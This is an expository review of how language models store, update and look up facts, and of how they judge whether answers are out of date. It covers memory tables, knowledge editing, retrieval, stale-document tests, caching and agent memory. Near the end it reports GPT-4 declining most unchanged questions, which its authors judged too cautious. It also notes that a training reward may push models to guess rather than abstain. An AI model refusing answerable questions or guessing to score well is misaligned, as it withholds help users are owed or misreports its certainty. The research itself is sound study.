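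DeepSeek's Engram looks up stored information by wording instead of topic. As the model processes text, Engram uses the last two or three tokens, such as the end of a name, to find entries in a very large table. A gate adjusts how strongly those entries affect the model based on the context. The computer can identify the entries before the model uses them, so it can keep the table in ordinary memory instead of the scarce memory on the AI chip. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that a table of 100 billion parameters slowed two small models by less than 3%.

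They also compared two models with the same total size and computation per token. One used 5.7 billion of its 26.7 billion parameters for Engram, and the other used them for more experts. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the model with Engram scored 19.4% and the other scored 19.2%. On TriviaQA, they scored 50.7% and 48.8%. Enlarging the Engram table to 18.5 billion parameters raised the PopQA score to 21.2%. Engram helped more with general reasoning, where one test score rose by five points.

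Switching the memory off has a much larger effect. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to zero, and the model's PopQA score fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. This drop indicates where the model stores facts, but not how many it would have learned without a table. A model trained without one would have stored many of the same facts elsewhere, as the equal-sized comparison suggests.

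Chen and colleagues also found that rare facts need the most precise storage. Compressing the table to about one bit per number lowered accuracy by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects, but by only 1.5 points for the most popular quarter.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in its Engram table. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) compares the model with two earlier ones on SimpleQA Verified, before any training as an assistant.

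| Model | Ordinary parameters | Engram parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | None | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 196 billion | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | None | 55.2% |

Much of the newer model's gain may come from its size. A straight line through the two older models' scores, plotted against the logarithm of size, gives about 40% for a model of 552 billion parameters and about 44% for one of 748 billion. The newer model's actual score falls between the two. This is weak evidence, because the line rests on only two points and the newer model also had different training data. But the result fits the idea that table parameters store facts roughly as well as ordinary ones while needing far less computation. The model still has to learn each fact from its training text.

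### Rewarding answers that match a corpus

Developers can also try to improve recall after the main training. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for sentences that fit Wikipedia's content. Software picks out the subject and object of each sentence and counts how often their words appear near each other in Wikipedia. A count of zero lowers the reward by 0.2, and a count of 20 or more raises it by 0.1. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

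Counting takes much less computation than asking another model to check each sentence, but it only roughly indicates whether a sentence is true. In a sample of 700 sentences that the researchers checked by hand, 81% of those with counts of at least 20 were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero. The method therefore penalises some true statements about rare facts, such as a village museum's correct phone number, which would probably have a count of zero.

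Accuracy still rose for all six models tested. On PopQA, it rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 12.3 points for the most popular. On the more obscure questions in SimpleQA, it rose by only 2.3 points. The corpus reward itself seems to matter. One small Llama model scored 18.5% on PopQA before training, 20.1% after training without the corpus reward, and 26.3% after training with it.

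Training used only 6,621 questions, so the models probably improved mainly by recalling facts they had already stored. Some of the gain may also come from guessing, because the reward for the final answer penalises a refusal as much as a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues report accuracy on these tests, but not how often the models gave a wrong answer instead of refusing.

### Training on newer text

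Developers can update a model by continuing to train it on recent text instead of starting again. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a benchmark for this approach. It supplies 114 Common Crawl dumps in date order, totaling 2.9 trillion tokens, and tests what a model retains as it trains on each new dump.

Models that trained only on new web dumps became much worse at predicting the older ones. Replay, which mixes old text into the training data, was essential to prevent this. But *TiC-LM* also found that whether forgetting old web text does harm depends on the subject.

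Replaying old training data can restore outdated facts along with ones that are still true. An old page about a museum may give both its founding year, which a question-answering assistant should retain, and a former phone number, which may be useful to forget. To keep only the founding year, developers would need to know which facts on the page had changed.

More frequent training still can't keep up with the fastest changes. Suppose a developer updates a model at regular intervals of length T, and each update teaches it every current fact perfectly. Averaging the survival formula, exp(−t/L), over the time between updates gives the share of questions for which its answer is still right:

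average accuracy = (L/T) × (1 − exp(−T/L))

The table uses the same illustrative mean lifetimes (L) as before.

| Fact | Mean lifetime | Yearly updates | Monthly updates | Daily updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 4 years | 88% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Opening hours | 1 year | 63% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Promotional price | 2 months | 17% | 79% | 99% |
| Air fare | 1 day | 0.3% | 3% | 63% |

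Real models would do worse, because preparing and testing an update takes time and a model is unlikely to learn a new price from one web page. Generating many restatements of each change might help, but Lin and colleagues tested whether a model could learn additional facts, not whether new answers would replace old ones. Monthly training could plausibly keep up with office-holders and perhaps opening hours, but even a perfect daily update would leave more than a third of answers about air fares wrong.

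### Changing one fact and what depends on it

Knowledge editing changes the parameters that seem to hold a fact, without retraining the model. Cheng and colleagues summarise the idea behind two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT. In many layers of a model, one set of parameters seems to recognise a pattern, such as a name, and another adds information associated with it. Researchers trace which layers matter for recalling a fact, then change the parameters so that the same pattern leads to a new answer.

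For example, after Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as British prime minister in July 2024, an editor might change only the answer to the first question below.

| Question | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer |
| Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Conservative | Labour |
| Who is the prime minister married to? | Akshata Murty | Victoria Starmer |
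| Who was the previous prime minister? | Liz Truss | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is the chancellor? | Jeremy Hunt | Rachel Reeves |
| Who was prime minister in 2023? | Rishi Sunak | Rishi Sunak |

A model could work out the new party and spouse by combining the edit with the facts it has already stored about Starmer. But if it has also stored "the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murty" as a separate fact, the edit may leave that answer unchanged. The new chancellor doesn't follow from the new prime minister, so that fact needs its own edit. The answer to the question about 2023 must stay the same, although that question uses nearly the same words as the first one.

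Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested editing methods with questions that take several steps, including one about the British prime minister's spouse. The methods usually changed the fact itself but failed on most questions that depended on it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues found similar problems in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the parameters. Both studies used models that are now old. Newer models may combine facts better, but that wouldn't remove separately stored copies of an old answer.

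Storing facts in a separate memory might make them easier to edit. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of one model's memory bank, its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%, so most of those facts depended on a small part of the bank. They suggested that developers could delete or update such blocks, but did not test this. Each block serves many documents on a topic, so replacing a block to correct a phone number could disturb other facts.

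Editing also requires someone to notice each change and find the new answer. This is easy when the fact is who heads a government, but tracking millions of phone numbers and prices would take a constantly updated database. A developer with such a database could let the model query it directly, without changing any parameters.

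## Does looking the answer up solve the problem?

Retrieval can supply a fact that a model never learned, or one that changed after its training data ended. This works only if the search finds a page with the answer, the page is still correct, and the model uses it. The search often misses the right page for a rare fact, and may return an outdated page for one that changes. Models often follow outdated pages even when they would have answered correctly without them.

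### When a paragraph helps and when it hurts

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA to find out when retrieval helps. PopQA turns about 14,000 Wikidata facts, such as who directed a film or where someone was born, into questions and ranks their subjects' popularity by Wikipedia page views. The best model, a version of GPT-3, correctly answered about 35% of all the questions, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000, so a larger model helped little.

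The researchers then added one paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to each question. With the added paragraph, a model of only 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 without it. GPT-3 also improved by seven percentage points when given the paragraph, mostly on unpopular subjects. On popular subjects, the paragraph made little difference or lowered its accuracy.

Retrieval corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of the questions and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on another 10%, for a net gain of seven points. Mallen and colleagues also report how often the retrieved paragraph contained the answer in each group of questions, and we can combine these figures to see how the paragraph affected GPT-3's answers.

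| | Share of questions | Correct without the paragraph | Correct with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph contains the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Paragraph doesn't contain the answer | 58% | 22% | 10% |

GPT-3's accuracy rose by about 33 points when it was given a useful paragraph, but fell by half when the paragraph was useless. It probably took wrong names from the useless paragraphs instead of relying on what it had learned.

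To avoid this, the researchers tried retrieving a paragraph only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. Small models needed retrieval for almost every question, while GPT-3 needed it for only 40% when the paragraphs came from a keyword search.

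*Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) refined the rule by considering how common both the subject and the relation are. Larger models could often recall popular relations of uncommon subjects, but they did worse than retrieval on rare combinations of subject and relation. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that a subject's fame does little to help models recall rarely stated facts about it.

Both rules account for how rare a fact is, but not for whether it changes. Most PopQA questions are about things like birthplaces and film directors, which stay the same. A rule that skips the search for popular subjects would skip it when a user asks who governs Germany, although that answer may well have changed since training. A rule for changing facts would need an estimate of how likely the answer is to be out of date.

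### Why search can miss a rare subject

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gives more weight to rare words. In a simple version, a word's weight is ln(N/n), where N is the total number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 20 million passages, a surname that appears in ten would have a weight of about 14.5, while "museum", if it appears in a million, would have a weight of about 3.0. A rare name therefore makes the right page easier to find, as long as it is spelled the same way in the question and on the page.

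Dense retrieval instead uses a neural network to turn each question and each passage into a list of numbers, then looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. This can match a question with a passage that expresses the same idea in other words. But the network has to learn from examples how to handle each name, so it has much the same difficulty with rare names as a language model does.

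In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found that dense retrieval often fails on questions as simple as "Where was Arve Furset born?". Keyword search found a passage containing the answer for 72.0% of the questions, while a dense retriever did so for 49.7%. The dense retriever worked well mainly for common names, and adding more training examples did not solve the problem. The PopQA results were similar in that keyword search worked better for the least popular subjects, although dense retrieval worked better overall.

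Dense retrievers have improved since then, but *With Argus Eyes* (2026) still finds "blind spots" for rare entities. It proposes estimating in advance which entities a retriever is likely to miss, so that operators can index them differently. Keyword search can fail for a different reason, because many obscure things share a name. A search for "village museum phone number" will return many museums, and the right one may not be near the top.

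Looking the answer up sometimes fails because there is no good page to find. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, then checked a random sample of 1,000. Wikipedia covered 567 of their subjects. A web search found usable evidence on 72% of the other 433, but that evidence neither confirmed nor refuted 42% of the model's claims about them. These subjects came from the model's own output, so it had at least some association with them. The web probably has even less on a village museum picked at random.

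### Newer models with web search

Current products can run several searches and open several pages, so they are much better at looking things up than GPT-3 was with one paragraph. Search clearly helped recent models on Hu and colleagues' questions about fast-changing facts, but it is hard to measure how much of a score comes from search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points out that a question is certain to require search only if its answer is missing from the model's training data. This is hard to guarantee for models with different training data, so the benchmark instead uses obscure subjects and questions with several steps.

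*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using 225 facts that all changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it tested. It excludes changes announced before February. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions without searching, presumably by inference, so a score with search should be compared with 23%, not zero. The study also examines cases where a search succeeds but the model doesn't use the evidence. One of its measures is how often a model answers from the short extracts in the search results without opening any page.

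Search helps least when the results are poor. *SealQA* (2025) tests models on questions chosen because web results for them conflict or don't help. On its larger set of hard questions, search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 11.8% to 15.0% and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.8% to 11.8%. These are old models and unusually hard questions, so the result is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

### One outdated document

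A page that search finds on the right subject can still be out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, September 2026) measured how much harm such a page can do. The researchers collected 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which official sources once supported one answer and now support another. Of these, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one medical case, doctors used to routinely give beta-blockers after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but newer guidance has narrowed the recommendation.

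The researchers first asked the model each question without a document. If it gave the current answer, they asked again with a document that supported the old answer. They called the second answer poisoned if it was no longer the current one. This method counts only errors that the document caused, because it leaves out questions the model got wrong without a document.

The wording around the document greatly affected how often it misled the models. On medical questions, a neutral version that gave only the document's year and recommendation turned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers wrong, and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew raised these rates to 66% and 75%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

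Labelling the old document "most current" had a less consistent effect. Without the instruction, the label raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but Llama's only from 30% to 34%. With the instruction, the label made almost no difference for either model.

The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong when the models were given an outdated document. The four open models were told to follow the document, and GPT-5.5 apparently was too.

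| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

Larger models were not consistently less likely to be misled by outdated documents. GPT-5.5 gave the current answer to most questions on its own, but in medicine it changed 74 of 83 such answers after being given one outdated document. It kept a larger share of its answers in the other subjects, though the samples there were small, with only 18 questions on software and 15 on platform policy.

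Some of this happens because models are following instructions. The operators of many retrieval systems tell the model to follow the retrieved documents, to stop it from making things up, and a model that follows an old document for that reason isn't necessarily misjudging the evidence. The neutral rates are better evidence that models rely on documents they shouldn't. Those rates ranged from 15% to 44% across the four subjects, but Ahmed and colleagues report them only for the two smallest models.

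The documents were also much simpler than real web pages. Each was a single statement of the old recommendation, with no surrounding text that might show it was out of date and no newer document to compare it with. The results show what can happen when search finds only an old page, which is probably more common for obscure subjects.

The researchers repeated the medical test with six open models, replacing each outdated document with an up-to-date one. The models corrected between 97% and 100% of their earlier errors, and no correct answer became wrong. So the models could use documents well, but they couldn't reliably recognize when a document no longer applied.

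### Why an expiry date works better than a publication date

The neutral documents in this experiment already included a year, which showed that the advice was old. To test how models use dates, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources clearly show when the old answer stopped being valid. They gave four models the old document and asked each question twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The old answer was right on the earlier date but wrong on the later one.

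They then repeated the test, this time stating when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The figures below show how much less often each model gave the old answer on the later date, in percentage points. A perfect model would score 100.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry in a sentence | Expiry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
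| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, even the 72-billion-parameter model switched from the old answer to the new one on only 6 of the 50 questions. Once it had the expiry date, it did so on all 50.

A document from 2015 may still be correct in 2026, so a publication date alone doesn't give a model enough reason to reject it. It also needs evidence that the advice has changed. An expiry date provides that evidence, so the model only has to compare two dates. Some of the failures with publication dates alone may therefore come from missing information rather than poor judgement, particularly for changes the model hadn't learned about.

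The researchers found more direct evidence that a comparison is involved. They copied the larger Qwen model's internal state for the earlier date into the model while it processed the prompt with the later date. This transferred almost all of the model's preference for the old answer, while copying the state for the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the same parts of the model also helped it compare ordinary dates and numbers.

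Smaller models can fail even after recognising a problem. When asked directly about the 87 outdated medical documents, Qwen2.5 7B labelled 76 "uncertain" and one "superseded". For 49 questions, it had called the outdated document uncertain and could answer correctly without a document. It still got 36 of them wrong when the prompt told it to follow the document. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones.

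A special offer usually has an end date, and a term of office often does. But nobody knows in advance when a village museum will change its phone number, so its web page can't include an end date for the number. Someone would have to mark the page as out of date after the change.

### Ranking newer pages higher

Search software could try to keep outdated documents away from the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a collection with one current and two outdated documents for each question, and scored each document as follows:

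score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document says it replaces an earlier one

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. When the dates were accurate, a ranking that used recency reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. For GPT-4o on legal questions, for example, the poisoning rate fell from 70% to 61%.

Most of the problem remains. One reason may be that recency is scored relative to the collection's full date range. If the documents span 40 years, one that is four years newer gains only 0.05 in score, and a slightly closer match in wording can outweigh that. The ranking also depends entirely on accurate dates. It made little difference when dates were missing, and it never selected the current document when they were wrong.

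Always choosing the newest document would be simpler, and it eliminated poisoning in an idealised test with correct dates. But the newest document isn't always the most reliable, because a directory may have copied an old phone number last week or a scammer may have planted a false one yesterday.

Outdated pages seem to do much less harm when the model also has a current one. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the correct evidence for 144 questions, and it answered 70.8% correctly. Adding outdated pages lowered its accuracy to 64.6%, or nine fewer correct answers. A mix of unhelpful pages of the kind search naturally returns lowered accuracy to 55.6%, and pages written to mislead the model lowered it to as low as 34.0%.

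When the only distractions were outdated pages, none of the three methods tested for sorting or filtering the pages beat giving the model every page. Filtering did help against one type of misleading page, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%.

### Copies of web pages

A web search may answer from a stored copy of a page rather than the live one, because fetching pages takes time and money. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) asked AI search services about 90 frequently changing pages and downloaded the pages directly at about the same time. For comparison, it repeated each question with a random tag added to the page's address, which forced the service to fetch the page again.

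Anthropic was the only company whose service reported when it had fetched each page. It had fetched 65% of the pages more than an hour before the question. The researchers judged 20 pages stale, against three failures in the comparison. They couldn't check the other services this way, and they present the experiment partly as evidence of how hard it is to judge freshness from outside.

How long a saved copy of a web page stays usable depends on the subject. In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) collected web pages for about 8,000 questions and fetched them again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after 7 days. They used the changes to estimate a half-life for each kind of question, the time by which half of the pages would have changed.

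Their system, FreshCache, uses the half-life to decide whether to reuse a stored answer. It estimates the chance that an answer is out of date after time t as

1 − 2^(−1.5t/h)

where h is the half-life. The factor of 1.5 allows for answers going out of date faster than individual pages. FreshCache reuses an answer only if this chance is at most 10%. Solving for t gives the last column of the table.

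| Kind of question | Half-life of the pages | Longest reuse of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| Companies and policies | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Finance and news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |

For traffic, weather and similar questions, the researchers assumed a half-life of 30 seconds and never reused anything. Many of the fastest-changing websites blocked their software, so the real half-life for live scores and prices may be shorter than three hours.

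The measured half-life for historical facts is only 22 days because it counts any change to the main text of a page, even if the answer stays the same. A small language model classified only 34.3% of 396 such changes as ones that would make a stored answer wrong. In a separate test, the researchers generated answers from the old and new versions of pages, and 17.2% of the changes led to an error. Page half-lives therefore make stored answers look less reliable than they are. The survival formula exp(−t/L) needs the lifetime of the fact, which is usually longer.

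Even so, matching the storage time to the subject worked well. An older method set a fixed time limit for each kind of question. After 24 hours, it avoided 72% of searches, but 14.9% of the answers it reused came from pages that had since changed. FreshCache avoided 98% of searches and reduced the share of outdated pages to 3.3%. A version with a small neural network reduced it to 0.1%, but reused far fewer answers on two other sets of questions, so some of what it had learned was specific to the first set.

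FreshCache could also check with a website whether a page had changed before using its saved copy. Only 11.3% of servers returned the standard reply for an unchanged page, so these checks saved few downloads.

*ChurnBench* (2026) concludes that staleness depends on how a system schedules its updates, not on the age of its copies. The benchmark also traces a wrong answer to its cause by checking whether the answer was correct when the system last refreshed the information. If it was, the stored copy is out of date; if not, the model made the mistake.

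### Agents that remember old facts

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps, may save facts in a memory and look them up days or months later. If it saves a new version of a fact without removing the old one, both will match a later question. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that had changed, such as the team a cyclist rides for. The memory might contain "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, later, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". On the 468 facts used for the final results, a similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

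Sorting the best matches by date put the current fact first far more often, but it could make the model's answers worse. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B, which received the first five search results.

| How the memory works | Current fact comes first | Correct answers without dates | Correct answers with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything, sorts by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
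| Keeps everything, sorts by date | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Replaces old versions | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Sorting by date left the old version in the results, and without dates the model had no way to tell which version was right. Qwen seems to have favoured whatever came last. When Murshed reversed the order of the results, sorting by date scored 13.9 points above the first method instead of 22.9 points below it. FreshPrompt, which greatly improved GPT-4's answers about changing facts, puts the newest extracts last, and this preference may be one reason to do so. Another model, GLM-4.6, did slightly better with sorting by date even in the original order.

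Dates solved nearly the whole problem here, although they did little in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They probably helped more here because the memory contained both versions of each fact. A model that sees two teams with two dates can choose the later one, whereas a model that sees only an old recommendation has nothing to compare it with.

Replacing old versions works only if the software can match statements about the same fact. When later statements used a short form of the name, such as "Sagan", a method that searched for the exact full name ranked the current fact first only 16.9% of the time. Software that could match short names did much better, especially when it applied the same matching to the question.

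Murshed also tested commercial and open-source memory systems on 150 facts. One system, Graphiti, correctly marked most of the outdated facts, but its standard search didn't use the marks. Using them raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%. Another method, ERASE, uses a language model to edit or delete related memories when new information arrives. With a strong model, 98.0% of answers were correct. A weaker model deleted facts that were still true, and no version of 13.3% of the facts could be found afterwards.

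Similarity is a poor way to detect a changed fact because the old and new versions often differ by very little, as when a museum changes its phone number. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) found that contradictory statements were on average slightly more similar (0.81) than paraphrases of the same fact (0.80). When required to answer, a small model with an ordinary memory gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases. Retiring the old value whenever a new one arrived for the same subject and relation cut this to between 0% and 3%. Yadav makes the product that retires values this way, and each test had only 20 to 30 simple, standardised examples.

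An outdated memory can also affect other memories. Suppose an agent saved a museum's opening hours, planned a visit for Monday and booked a train. If the museum then starts closing on Mondays, the plan and the booking also need to change, because they depend on the hours. *PACMI* (2026) tests memory systems on such chains. *STALE* (2026), which uses 400 scenarios, reports that these knock-on changes are especially difficult for models. It also found that models may recognise an outdated memory without applying the new information, and that they are easily misled by questions worded as if the old fact were still true.

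Keeping a link to the original source doesn't prevent these errors. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies agents that inherit notes with correct links to the records behind them. A newer record may have replaced the linked one, but the agent finds out only if it uses one of its limited checks on that note.

### Changes between the answer and the action

A fact can also change after the agent has looked it up correctly. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces works that will cut power to the restaurant's district from 19:50, so the choice is no longer right by dinner time.

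If the user acts a time g after the search, the survival formula limits the chance that the fact still holds to at most exp(−g/L), even if the information was current when it was found. For an air fare that lasts a day on average, a gap of eight hours lowers the chance to at most 72%. Merimi and colleagues call this limit a freshness ceiling. The agent can get past it only by checking again or by applying later news to decisions it has already made.

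In tests with invented decisions and news, models changed a decision in 91% to 100% of cases when they received the relevant news. Delivering the news was harder, because it might mention only an electricity substation and not the restaurant. The researchers had a model write down, at the time of each decision, what events would change it. In one test, matching news against these conditions delivered 92% of the important items, compared with 62% for matching it against the text of the decision alone.

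Some models then abandoned plans unnecessarily. When the related disruption would end before the planned activity began, Qwen3-235B abandoned the plan every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always kept it.

### When retrieval is reliable

If we ignore the cases in which a model answers correctly without help from the search, the chance that a looked-up answer is right when someone uses it is roughly

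f × exp(−a/L) × u

Here f is the chance that the search finds a page stating the answer, a is the age of the information when the user acts on it, and u is the chance that the model uses the page correctly. The values in the table are illustrative, and u is 0.95 throughout.

| Fact and source | f | Age a | Mean lifetime L | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village museum's founding year, any page | 0.6 | Any | Unlimited | 0.57 |
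| Its phone number, own website | 0.6 | 1 month | 5 years | 0.56 |
| Its phone number, old directory | 0.6 | 3 years | 5 years | 0.31 |
| Air fare, yesterday's copy | 0.95 | 1 day | 1 day | 0.33 |
| Air fare, airline's live data | 0.95 | 5 minutes | 1 day | 0.90 |

Only better search or a more prominent page would help much with the museum's founding year. Getting the phone number right requires both a search that finds the right museum and a source that the museum keeps up to date.

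The value of u depends on what else the model receives. It should be high when the model has one current page, as with the up-to-date medical documents, or several dated versions that include the current one. It is much lower when the results conflict and have no dates. If the museum has changed its number without updating any page, even a perfect search will find only the old number.

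## Can a model tell that its answer may be out of date?

Even without looking anything up, a model could warn a user that an answer may have changed. To do this well, it needs freshness awareness, the ability to judge whether what it knows may have changed since training. Under the survival formula, exp(−t/L), the model needs a rough idea of L, how long such a fact usually lasts, and of t, the time since its effective cutoff. To work out t, it must know both that cutoff and today's date.

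A mistake about any of these can make an old answer seem safe to rely on. The table shows the effect for a head of government when the model's knowledge is 18 months old. It uses the same illustrative mean lifetime of four years as before.

| What the model assumes | Estimated chance that the answer is still right |
|---|---|
| The correct lifetime, cutoff and date | 69% |
| Heads of government last 20 years on average | 93% |
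| Its knowledge ends a year later than it really does | 88% |
| Today is the day its knowledge ends | 100% |

A model needn't calculate this number to give a sensible warning, but it does need the same three pieces of information.

### How often the answer changes

The simplest judgement for a model to make is whether an answer can change at all. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, call a question evergreen if its answer stays the same and mutable if it doesn't. They collected 4,757 questions, most of them from users of an AI chat assistant, had linguists label them, and translated them to cover seven languages. They then trained a small classifier on part of the set and compared it with 12 general-purpose models on the rest. They used the weighted F1 score, which combines how often a model is right when it assigns a label with how many of the questions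 that should get that label do, and has a maximum of 1. The small classifier scored 0.91, the best general model 0.88, GPT-4.1 0.81 and random guessing 0.64.

Some of the classifier's errors were about wording, such as treating the most popular social network in the world as a fixed fact and the area of Liechtenstein as a changeable one. Other errors are harder to avoid. The number of books Stephen King has written can change because he is alive, but the number written by a dead author is more or less settled. A model may therefore need current information, such as whether an author is still alive, to judge whether its answer could be out of date.

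A model's uncertainty about its answer is a poor indicator of whether that answer changes over time. In the 11 models for which Pletenev and colleagues could measure uncertainty, it correlated with changeability at no more than 0.35. They also recorded whether GPT-4o searched the web for each of 400 of the questions. Its searches correlated with changeability at 0.66 or more, and with the measures of uncertainty at 0.36 at most. OpenAI hasn't explained what triggered the searches, but by 2025 the product was evidently searching more often for questions with changeable answers.

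*How often do Answers Change?* sorts questions into twelve classes by how soon their answers are likely to change, from within an hour to never. These classes can separate an air fare from a head of government, which a yes-or-no label would group together because both change. Six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters tried to classify the 4,031 questions in the paper's dataset, RecencyQA, from the wording alone. Gemma 3 27B had the highest score for choosing the exact class, at 52%, and Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest for coming within one class, at 81%.

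Those scores depend on the accuracy of the labels, which came from another language model. Llama 3.3 70B classified each question 13 times, and the researchers used its most common answer as the label. To check the labels, six graduate students classified 240 of the questions, with three students on each. The students' majority answer matched the label 76% of the time and was within one class of it 81% of the time. The best model may therefore be close to the highest score that such labels allow. But the comparison is loose because the students also saw a short description of the circumstances, which the models in this test did not.

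Coming within one class isn't always good enough. Answers that last four months, one year and four years on average would fall into neighbouring classes, but six months after a model's cutoff, their chances of still being right are 22%, 61% and 88% respectively.

For 1,121 of the questions, the rate of change depends on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same for years. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B classify such questions in two described situations that called for different classes. It chose the right class 47% of the time in the first situation and 45% in the second, but was right in both only 15% of the time. If the two results had been independent, it would have been right in both about 21% of the time. Gemma seems to have often kept the same class when the situation changed.

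Some of these questions may just be ambiguous. The researchers counted a question as dependent on circumstances if Llama's 13 classifications of it differed, even when a vote among three other models had the opposite result.

### Using a fact's lifetime to lower confidence

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, predicted how many years facts stay true and used the predictions to adjust a system's confidence. They trained small models on facts with known start and end dates and on news sentences that mention a duration. For questions people had typed into a search engine, 65% of the predictions were within three years of the true lifetime, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. Most of the answers lasted between one and ten years, so an error of three years is still large.

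They then took two question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018 and tested them against the correct answers in 2021, by which time about half had changed. For each question, they multiplied the system's confidence by the predicted chance that the answer would last three years. If a system was 80% confident and the answer had a 50% chance of lasting that long, its adjusted confidence would be 40%.

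Adjusting confidence using predicted lifetimes cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.27 to 0.13 for one system and from 0.43 to 0.24 for the other. Much of this improvement had little to do with individual facts, since the gaps still fell to 0.18 and 0.26 when Zhang and Choi lowered confidence by the same amount on every question. Using predicted lifetimes also did little to help either system rank its correct answers above its wrong ones. Knowing that three years have passed is a good reason for less confidence in general, and predicted lifetimes added a smaller benefit.

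GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. Zhang and Choi conclude that it declined too often. They are probably right, though some answers in the second group may have changed by 2023, when they ran the test.

### Where the model's knowledge ends

A model's statement of its cutoff is unreliable, as GPT-OSS-120B's was. Pęzik and colleagues note that a model may state too early a date while inventing events from long after its training. A better test is whether a model can tell if it knows a particular fact.

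Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. A model first chose the right value from three or four options. A separate question listed each value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with an admission that it was guessing. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's.

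GPT-5 chose the right value 76% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 27%, but it claimed to know only 38% of the values. Even when it said it was guessing, it was right 61% of the time in the first test. Some of the gap between its accuracy and its claims is reasonable, because a model may be able to pick out the most likely of four share prices without being able to recall the price unaided.

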